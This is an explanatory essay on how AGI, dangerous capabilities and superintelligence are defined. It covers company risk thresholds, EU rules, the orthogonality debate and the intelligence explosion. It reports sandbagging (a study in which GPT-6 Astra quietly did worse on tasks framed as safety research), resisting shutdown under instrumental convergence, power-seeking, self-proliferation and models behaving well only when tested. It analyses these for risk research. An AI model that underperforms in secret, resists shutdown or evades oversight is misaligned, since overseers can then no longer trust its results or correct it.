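Testing would not settle other disagreements. Musser explains that Agüera y Arcas regards language as an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains access to a much broader range of abilities. People are different, since some who lose their language after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. On Agüera y Arcas's view, Astra's release made no difference to whether AGI had been achieved. If Walsh found a hundred childishly simple tasks that Astra failed, Agüera y Arcas could accept every result and still call it AGI.

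Goertzel's judgement mixes the two kinds of disagreement. He told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Other users could dispute that observation, but even if it is accurate, a machine that does an expert's work faster may already outperform the expert by an employer's standards.

The three OpenAI leaders probably gave different answers more because they defined AGI differently than because they had different information, since all three could see the company's results. Chen's 80% is especially hard to interpret because the report of his remark gives neither an endpoint nor a scale.

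Johnson told Information Age that she did not believe Astra was AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That is a reason to withhold judgement rather than to conclude that Astra isn't AGI. She also objected that the charter's standard rewards economic productivity over care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. No score on an office test could settle that objection, because it is about what AGI ought to mean.

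### Whether later models changed the verdicts

By the end of November, newer models had strengthened the case mainly where Astra was already strong. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 clearly beat Astra on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, but a higher score on the same games doesn't show that a model can acquire "any skill a human can".

It also doesn't provide the missing human comparisons for DeepMind's levels or for paid work, or any information about long-term memory. In his November forecast, Legg still placed even minimal AGI in the future. The verdict under the permissive definition was already yes and has not changed. Marcus and Brundage's bet runs until the end of 2027, and the judges may take months after that to decide.

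## Capability lists and thresholds written for risk

OpenAI's safety rules for a model such as Astra start from a possible harm and work back to the abilities that a system, or a person using it, would need to cause that harm. The rules don't depend on whether the model is AGI.

### Nine dangerous capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine capabilities that could contribute to extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

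| Capability | What a model that has it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find flaws in computer systems, write code to exploit them and avoid detection |
| Deception | Tell believable lies and keep track of what it has to conceal |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, or get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain influence among many competing actors |
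| Weapons acquisition | Help people obtain or build weapons, including new kinds |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or adapt existing ones for dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Recognise whether people are training it, testing it or using it |
| Self-proliferation | Escape its computer environment, earn money and run copies of itself |

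Shevlane and colleagues left general intelligence off their list of nine dangerous capabilities. They also left out broadly useful skills such as understanding text, though many attacks would need them. Most of the nine are useful for attacking or influencing people. Situational awareness is dangerous mainly because it could help a misaligned system behave well whenever someone is checking.

A model doesn't need all nine capabilities to be dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it is misaligned. A user, a hired worker or another AI system may be able to supply a necessary ability that the model lacks.

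Evaluators can test for each capability separately, which is one reason the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna proposes talking about capabilities instead of intelligence. One test of manipulation is a Google DeepMind game called Make-me-say, in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. The game is easy to score, but a model that can steer someone towards a word may not be able to change their vote. Tests of capabilities can therefore lack construct validity too, although it is easier to see what a test of manipulation should involve than what a test of intelligence should.

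### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, started from a single harm, in which AI systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith focused on systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability:* the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
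- *Agentic planning:* it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, based on a picture of how the world works.
- *Strategic awareness:* that picture is accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

Advanced capability is necessary because a system that seeks power without the skill to get it is no threat to humanity as a whole. The main reason to expect AI to seek power is that most objectives are easier to achieve with more money, more computing power or less interference. Agentic planning matters because this affects a system's behaviour only if it chooses actions for their consequences. Strategic awareness matters because a planner must also understand that such advantages exist and how to get them. Carlsmith's rough test for this awareness is whether the system could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen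 if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

AlphaGo plans its moves, but its model of the world covers only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. Carlsmith thinks the same is true of self-driving cars. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature without planning anything. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning either, unless it produces the plan in order to advance its objectives.

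None of this requires AGI. A system could outdo the best hackers and propagandists, make plans and understand its own position, yet be unable to follow a film. It doesn't have to keep learning after training either, the ability several commentators found missing in Astra. Carlsmith also decided against using transformative AI as the standard, because the transformation of society was what he was trying to predict.

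The category has no precise boundary. The tasks that bring power change with technology and society, so a skill that makes a system dangerous today may matter less once defenders have it too. Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold, so the category includes some systems that would not be very threatening. He also doubted that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for this danger.

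### Three companies' thresholds

Developers have turned similar lists into rules for their own models. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of a specific ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. Eight of these policies include conditions for halting development.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so. Anthropic sets out its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI does so in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which in May OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach.

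| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Biology and chemistry; hacking; AI self-improvement |
| Wording of one threshold | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and use, potentially catastrophic weapons | Could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings if misused | "Automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
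| Evidence | Tests and expert judgement, with no decisive test fixed in advance | Early-warning tests, including studies with people, as part of a broader assessment | Tests and expert judgement, with advice from an internal group of leaders |
| Safeguard | Filters on questions and answers, vetting of users who want exemptions, protection against theft of the model | Safety and security measures in proportion to the severity of the risk | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |

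All three companies have thresholds for weapons and AI research, but OpenAI has none for manipulation. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI tracks only capabilities that meet five criteria, including that the risk be measurable. OpenAI puts less understood dangers into separate "research categories".

The hacking threshold in the table is OpenAI's "High" level, which is below "Critical". A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, calls the High wording vague and objects to the word "automating", because AI might make human hackers far more productive before it can replace them. According to the review, the High threshold for biology is also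 unclear, because it doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them.

Companies sometimes take precautions because tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

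Applying a numerical threshold still requires judgement. Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress reaches double its previous pace and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

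The company that developed a model usually decides whether it has crossed a risk threshold, even though that company stands to lose from a delay. OpenAI's board once had similar power to declare AGI. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, criticises Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic's policy provides for external review of some of its risk reports, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that some commitments Anthropic used to make unilaterally are now only recommendations to the whole industry.

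### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for the ability to help people produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 for the ability to help them develop new ones. The CB-1 threshold, quoted in the table, concerns people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree.

A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. The model crosses the threshold if the team no longer has to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, as it would with only the AI of 2023.

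A model at CB-1 gets the safeguards listed in the table. For a model at CB-2, Anthropic would cover a wider range of uses with protections that are at least as strong, and would give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A model can therefore add considerable danger and still be below CB-2, because reaching CB-2 requires being able to replace a team's specialist, not just help the team.

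Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, says that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had judged serious enough to keep Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limited its ability to stand in for scarce experts.

Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 in November either. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, teams used the model on scientific planning tasks, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often cited research that was only superficially relevant, and it overestimated how new its ideas were.

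These results support Anthropic's decision. The model saved a lot of time but its plans had poor feasibility, which suggests that it is a fast assistant without the specialist's judgement that CB-2 is about. The evidence is limited, though, because some teams had trouble with the software around the model, and better software might have produced better plans. Graders also estimated the 15 days rather than measuring teams working without AI.

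Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but wanted to know what result would have changed it, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Anthropic doesn't answer that question in its policy, and says there that it can't yet give highly specific details of the tests that will decide such questions. MCNAIR, which reviewed the earlier judgement on Mythos 5.1, also noted that the judgement depended on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR could find dated from May.

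Anthropic also takes precautions with models it judges to be below its thresholds. It released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Claude Fable 5, although it judged both models to be below CB-2. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable 5 was launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones from biologists, because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, and researchers can apply for access to the less restricted version. The danger posed by the same capabilities therefore depends on who can use them and with which safeguards.

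The concern about misuse has already arisen in practice. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 AI models for tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

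This is good evidence that the models of the time did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, however well the models answered written questions about biology. But only about nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. Even if twice as many people had finished in the AI group as in the other group, chance could have explained the difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

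A trial of this size also can't detect rare successes. If AI enabled one novice in a thousand to make a weapon, a group of about 77 would probably not include such a person. Yet one success could be catastrophic, so the average novice's result can't rule out the danger.

We can learn little from the trial about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. The remaining obstacle may be practical skill, such as keeping cells alive, which would make better written advice less useful than expected. But newer models may also be better at spotting a beginner's mistakes and explaining how to fix them. Only a new trial could settle whether they help beginners more. The original trial's result is also largely irrelevant to CB-2, which concerns expert teams.

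### Legal terms in the EU and the US

Unlike the companies' thresholds, which start from harm, the EU's AI Act starts from generality. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. This standard is much less demanding than AGI, because the model doesn't have to match human performance on any particular task. The Act doesn't specify how many tasks a model must be able to perform for its generality to be "significant".

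The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as carrying *systemic risk* if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, among other duties.

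Computation is evidence of capability here, not its definition. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. This partly answers the objection that computation is a crude measure, because the Commission could still designate a very capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations. But it would have to notice the model first, whereas a developer can calculate the amount of computation before training begins.

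The EU AI Act's voluntary Code of Practice names four specific risks for developers to address: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies have begun to adapt their own rules to such laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, uses "systemic" to describe both the EU's systemic risks and the catastrophic risks covered by a California law.

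An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). A widely used federal definition from 2020 covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That includes spam filters, so "Super Intelligence" may now refer to a spam filter in a government document and to a machine far beyond human ability in a research paper.

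The new name doesn't decide which rules apply to a system. "Significant generality" does, even though it sounds much less dramatic.

### Superhuman in one field, mediocre elsewhere

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that, if progress stays uneven, the first society-wide harms will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere. For example, a system might design dangerous viruses better than any specialist but be unable to plan a trip or do most office work.

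| Standard | Verdict on the virus designer |
|---|---|
| Definitions of AGI that require breadth | Not AGI |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Superhuman but narrow |
| Carlsmith's category | Outside it, without planning or strategic awareness |
| Shevlane and colleagues' list | Dangerous, because it helps people acquire weapons |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Crossed, if a capable team could manage everything except the design |
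| EU rules on systemic risk | Probably outside them, for lack of generality |

The harm-based lists give the most useful answer. Carlsmith's category rightly excludes the system, because it would not seek power and the danger comes from whoever uses it. Whether the system meets CB-2 depends on the other steps. If spreading the virus also required a rare specialist whom the system couldn't replace, the team still couldn't spread it.

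The gap in the EU rules is more worrying. The Act's systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models, and someone could train a specialised biology model with far less computation than a leading chatbot needs. Company policies such as Anthropic's don't fill the gap, because they bind only the company that adopts them. If a university or a small firm built the virus designer, the model might cross every relevant threshold without anyone being obliged to check.

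Transformer accepts that some risks, such as loss of control, depend on AGI. Carlsmith's category suggests otherwise, because a system could seek power effectively without being good at most human tasks. Carlsmith seems right that full generality isn't necessary. But a system that understands people and institutions well enough to have strategic awareness will probably be fairly general, so Transformer's claim may be roughly right in practice.

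### What the lists and tests can miss

A list can cover only harms that someone has thought of. Shevlane and colleagues warn that very capable models might find routes to their goals that people did not foresee, and that developers can overlook abilities their models already have. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its results. Google DeepMind revises its framework at least once a year to add new threats, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), but a model could acquire an unlisted ability between revisions. Broad measures of performance remain useful because a sharp improvement at many ordinary tasks gives a developer grounds to look for dangerous abilities that aren't on the list.

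Separate thresholds can also miss dangerous combinations of capabilities. Suppose a model isn't good enough at hacking to break into a well-defended network, and isn't persuasive enough to cross a threshold for manipulation. It might still talk one employee into revealing a password and then use it to get into the network. Evaluators who tested each skill separately would find no reason to stop the model's release. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest situations to involve several capabilities at once and call for research into which combinations are most dangerous.

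A low score may also reflect a poor prompt or a refusal. Developers can reduce refusals by testing a version with less safety training, as Anthropic did when it measured how well Opus 5.5 could run a simulated influence campaign. *Sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, is harder to deal with. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of graded items when the work was described as research on capabilities, but only about 10% on matched tasks described as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work. These weren't tests for dangerous capabilities, but they show that the way a task is described can change a model's score without changing what the model can do.

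OpenAI's 2025 framework puts sandbagging among the research categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds. Yet a model that could sandbag well might appear below every threshold the framework does set. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

Even perfect capability tests would not measure propensity, or what a model tends to do. If two models hack equally well but only one attacks systems without permission, both fall on the same side of a hacking threshold. Ignoring propensity makes sense for misuse, because the user supplies the harmful intention and may get around the model's refusals, but it is inadequate for loss of control.

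Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends on more than capability. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic expects that a developer may at first be able to argue that its models are too weak to carry out catastrophic sabotage. As models improve, the developer will also need monitoring, restrictions on access and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage. That evidence is hard to get. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down doesn't show what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

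## Whether arguments for AI risk depend on the word "intelligence"

Companies can write thresholds for dangerous capabilities without using the word "intelligence". The best-known philosophical argument that AI could end humanity uses it in both premises, so the argument may fail if the word changes meaning between them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it roughly like this:

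1. *The singularity claim.* AI far more intelligent than people is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. *The orthogonality thesis.* Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. *The conclusion.* A superintelligent system may therefore pursue goals that harm people, and nobody could stop it.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the orthogonality thesis in terms of *final goals*, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An AI system's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows for minor exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

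Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for more than choosing good means. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be an excellent planner. An AI system might miss moral facts that a fully rational being would grasp, and still be very good at reaching its goals.

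In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any mind that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest".

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the use of this possibility to suggest that hostile AI is likely. Bostrom partly fills the gap with the *instrumental convergence thesis*, that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A system can't count sand or make paperclips while switched off, so either goal gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. It could therefore come into conflict with people without having a hostile goal. But neither thesis covers how often developers will produce systems with dangerous goals, which depends on how they build and train them.

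The singularity claim is stronger than the argument requires, because a substantial chance that AI will escape human control is enough to conclude that there is a risk. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a LessWrong discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, a reader objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that it *could* escape human control. Müller and Cannon agreed that certainty might not be necessary.

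### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

An argument is invalid if it depends on a word changing its meaning. An example is "Feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark." Each premise is true in a different sense of "light", but the conclusion is false.

Müller and Cannon think the argument about AI has the same fault. In their view, the singularity claim is about *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but more powerful and includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. They accept both premises on these readings, but think the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

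They try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they find the orthogonality thesis doubtful, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that it was pointless, and a far more capable mind should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the system would threaten humanity's existence. Chess programs are already superhuman, but they process only what happens on the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a chess computer that seeks more computing power and a secure electricity supply because these would help it win. To do this, it would have to reason about the world outside chess. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could do so would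 never consider whether winning at chess was worthwhile.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go program. Believers in the risk argument suppose that the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but that it would never conclude that killing everyone is bad or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon find this division arbitrary.

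They don't conclude that AI is safe. They think a system with only instrumental intelligence could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they allow that there may be a sound argument for existential risk that they haven't considered.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a statement from accepting it. A more intelligent system is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If a Go program measures value only by games won, the statement "killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal" is false by its measure. If the statement means that killing everyone would reduce the world's happiness, the program can accept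 it without changing its behaviour, because its goal has nothing to do with happiness.

Häggström treats reflection on goals in the same way. Suppose a system that maximises paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. It might switch for the sake of paperclips if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it but offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return. Bostrom gives a more ordinary example, in which an agent adopts keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

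The singularity claim requires a system with a wide range of abilities, which may include reasoning about ethics as well as any philosopher, but it doesn't require the system to change its goals as a result. This is a good answer to Müller and Cannon's charge that the argument uses two senses of "intelligence", because they treat the tendency to revise goals, which is a propensity, as part of a capability.

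Häggström's reply is weaker on whether real systems would resemble the paperclip maximiser, which has one fixed goal and judges everything by it. He acknowledges some circularity, because the two sides disagree partly about whether such stable goals are possible. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant offered AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, as an example of a superintelligent system whose goal never changes. Another objected that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it doesn't show that a system could reason about its goals and still keep them. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis and argues that physically possible agents, as well as theoretical ones like AIXI, could have essentially arbitrary goals.

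Human behaviour is weak evidence for either side. As another participant pointed out, someone who was brought up to make paperclips and stopped after leaving home may have made them only to please their parents, in which case their final goal might not have changed. People who change their deepest values don't always change them for the better, and many intelligent people have pursued cruel goals for most of their lives.

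### What each side still has to defend

Müller and Cannon's objection is reassuring only if reflection would lead a superintelligent system towards morality. Häggström calls the assumptions behind this hope the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

- Objective moral truths exist.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

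Human survival would also require those truths to favour keeping people alive. Bostrom considered the possibility that only pleasure matters morally. A superintelligent system that acted on this might convert as much matter as possible, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it.

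If each of these four claims has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, all four together have only a 41% chance. Häggström argues that the risk is real as long as the Tall Order is uncertain. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the risk is large. He put the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe within 100 years at around 10%, for reasons he gave in a separate book.

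Armstrong suggested a middle possibility to Häggström, in which reflection might lead systems to one of several stable goals, depending on where they start. Developers would then have less freedom to choose a system's goals than the orthogonality thesis implies, but they would still need to start the system close enough to a good goal.

Defenders of the risk argument have work to do at every step, though they can state it without the word "intelligence":

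| Original step | The same step without "intelligence" | What its defenders still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI will far exceed human intelligence and escape control | AI will become much better than people at predicting events, making plans and gaining resources, and may use these skills to escape control | That AI will progress this far, and that human defences won't keep up |
| Any level of intelligence can go with any goal | Being good at these things doesn't guarantee goals that are good for people | That reflection won't reliably correct harmful goals |
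| A superintelligent system may pursue harmful goals | Developers may build a system with these skills and harmful goals | How likely current and future training methods are to produce such goals |

The restated argument depends on facts about AI systems and their training, and no definition of intelligence can supply those facts.

### Weaker and stronger senses of "superintelligence"

The singularity claim also depends on how far a system has to surpass people. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines top-expert-dominating AI as AI that at least matches the top human experts. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks.

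Some people now use "superintelligence" much more loosely, for AI that is better than people at certain tasks, such as some kinds of programming, but loses track of long projects. Others want to keep the word for a system far beyond any human. A third group would let the weaker sense spread and use "overwhelming superintelligence" for the more frightening kind of AI, which could outthink humanity as a whole.

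"Overwhelming" is a problematic description of an AI system because whether the system could overwhelm people also depends on their defences, whether it takes them by surprise and how well they work together. The suggested term "takeover-capable AI" makes this dependence on people's ability to resist explicit. It also fits the risk argument best, because a system that could take over is dangerous whether or not it is superintelligent. However, it is a poor term for measuring progress, since nobody can safely test directly whether a system could take over.

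Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that AI's intelligence can be measured on a single scale from below human level to above it. They expect AI to combine strengths and weaknesses in ways unfamiliar in people. If so, there may be no particular moment when AI "exceeds human intelligence".

### The intelligence explosion

A system that couldn't escape human control might still be able to design one that could. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The risk argument doesn't require an explosion, because AI could also surpass people gradually, but an explosion would leave less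 time to notice and correct mistakes.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides Good's reasoning into three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise assumes that no disaster or deliberate decision prevents the next step. Chalmers thinks the most crucial assumption is the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

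Small changes to this assumption make a large difference. If every generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 25th is nearly 11 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation will ever be more than about 21% above the starting point.

These percentages make sense only if intelligence can be measured on a scale where "10% more intelligent" has a meaning. Chalmers points out that if the argument succeeds on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another. Scores of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 grow tenfold at each step, but their logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the logarithms were the measure of intelligence, it would grow by the same amount at each step, and there would be no explosion.

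Chalmers therefore also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires an ability, G, that helps to produce systems with more of G, and another ability, H, that people care about and that rises with G. For example, G might be programming and H some kind of reasoning. If systems that are good at programming build systems that are even better at it, and reasoning improves along with programming, both abilities could explode. This version makes clear that an explosion in one ability wouldn't automatically spread to the rest. Researchers would have to find out, for example, whether AI that rapidly improved at programming also improved at persuasion.

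### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) asks which quantity is supposed to grow. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. The main criticism is that the hypothesis requires extremely fast growth over a very long time. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

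Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find, as they have in medicine. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved less than one. Bottlenecks can also slow growth. If AI made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole process would be only ten times as fast.

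These objections apply to any version of the explosion, including the one with G and H. But they don't rule out a shorter burst of growth, and an increase of much less than a thousandfold might be enough to produce systems that people can't control.

Thorstad's question about the quantity applies most strongly to hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a roughly 33-million-fold increase. Few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in areas such as weather prediction and chess ratings.

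Whether chess ability appears to grow linearly or exponentially depends on the scale. Every additional 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad's evidence is good reason to doubt that computing power translates directly into ability, but it can't show that ability grows only linearly without an agreed way to measure it.

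### AI that speeds up AI research

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking how much AI speeds up AI research. Forecasters often call this speed-up *uplift*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, uses estimates of uplift and AI revenue to work out how much effective computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) it would take to automate coding fully.

Evidence from late 2026 is mixed on whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability rose at a steady rate. In late November, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu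 said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) found signs of acceleration elsewhere, in OpenAI's data on how badly its models predict unseen code. Their prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI's help had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast also suggests acceleration.

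These findings may all be correct, because they are about different companies and different measures of progress. The OpenAI data also don't identify the cause of the acceleration, since a better training method invented by people could have the same effect. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, are a precedent. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does not attribute the change to a single cause, and the change coincided with several developments in how companies trained and ran their models. One of its measures, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

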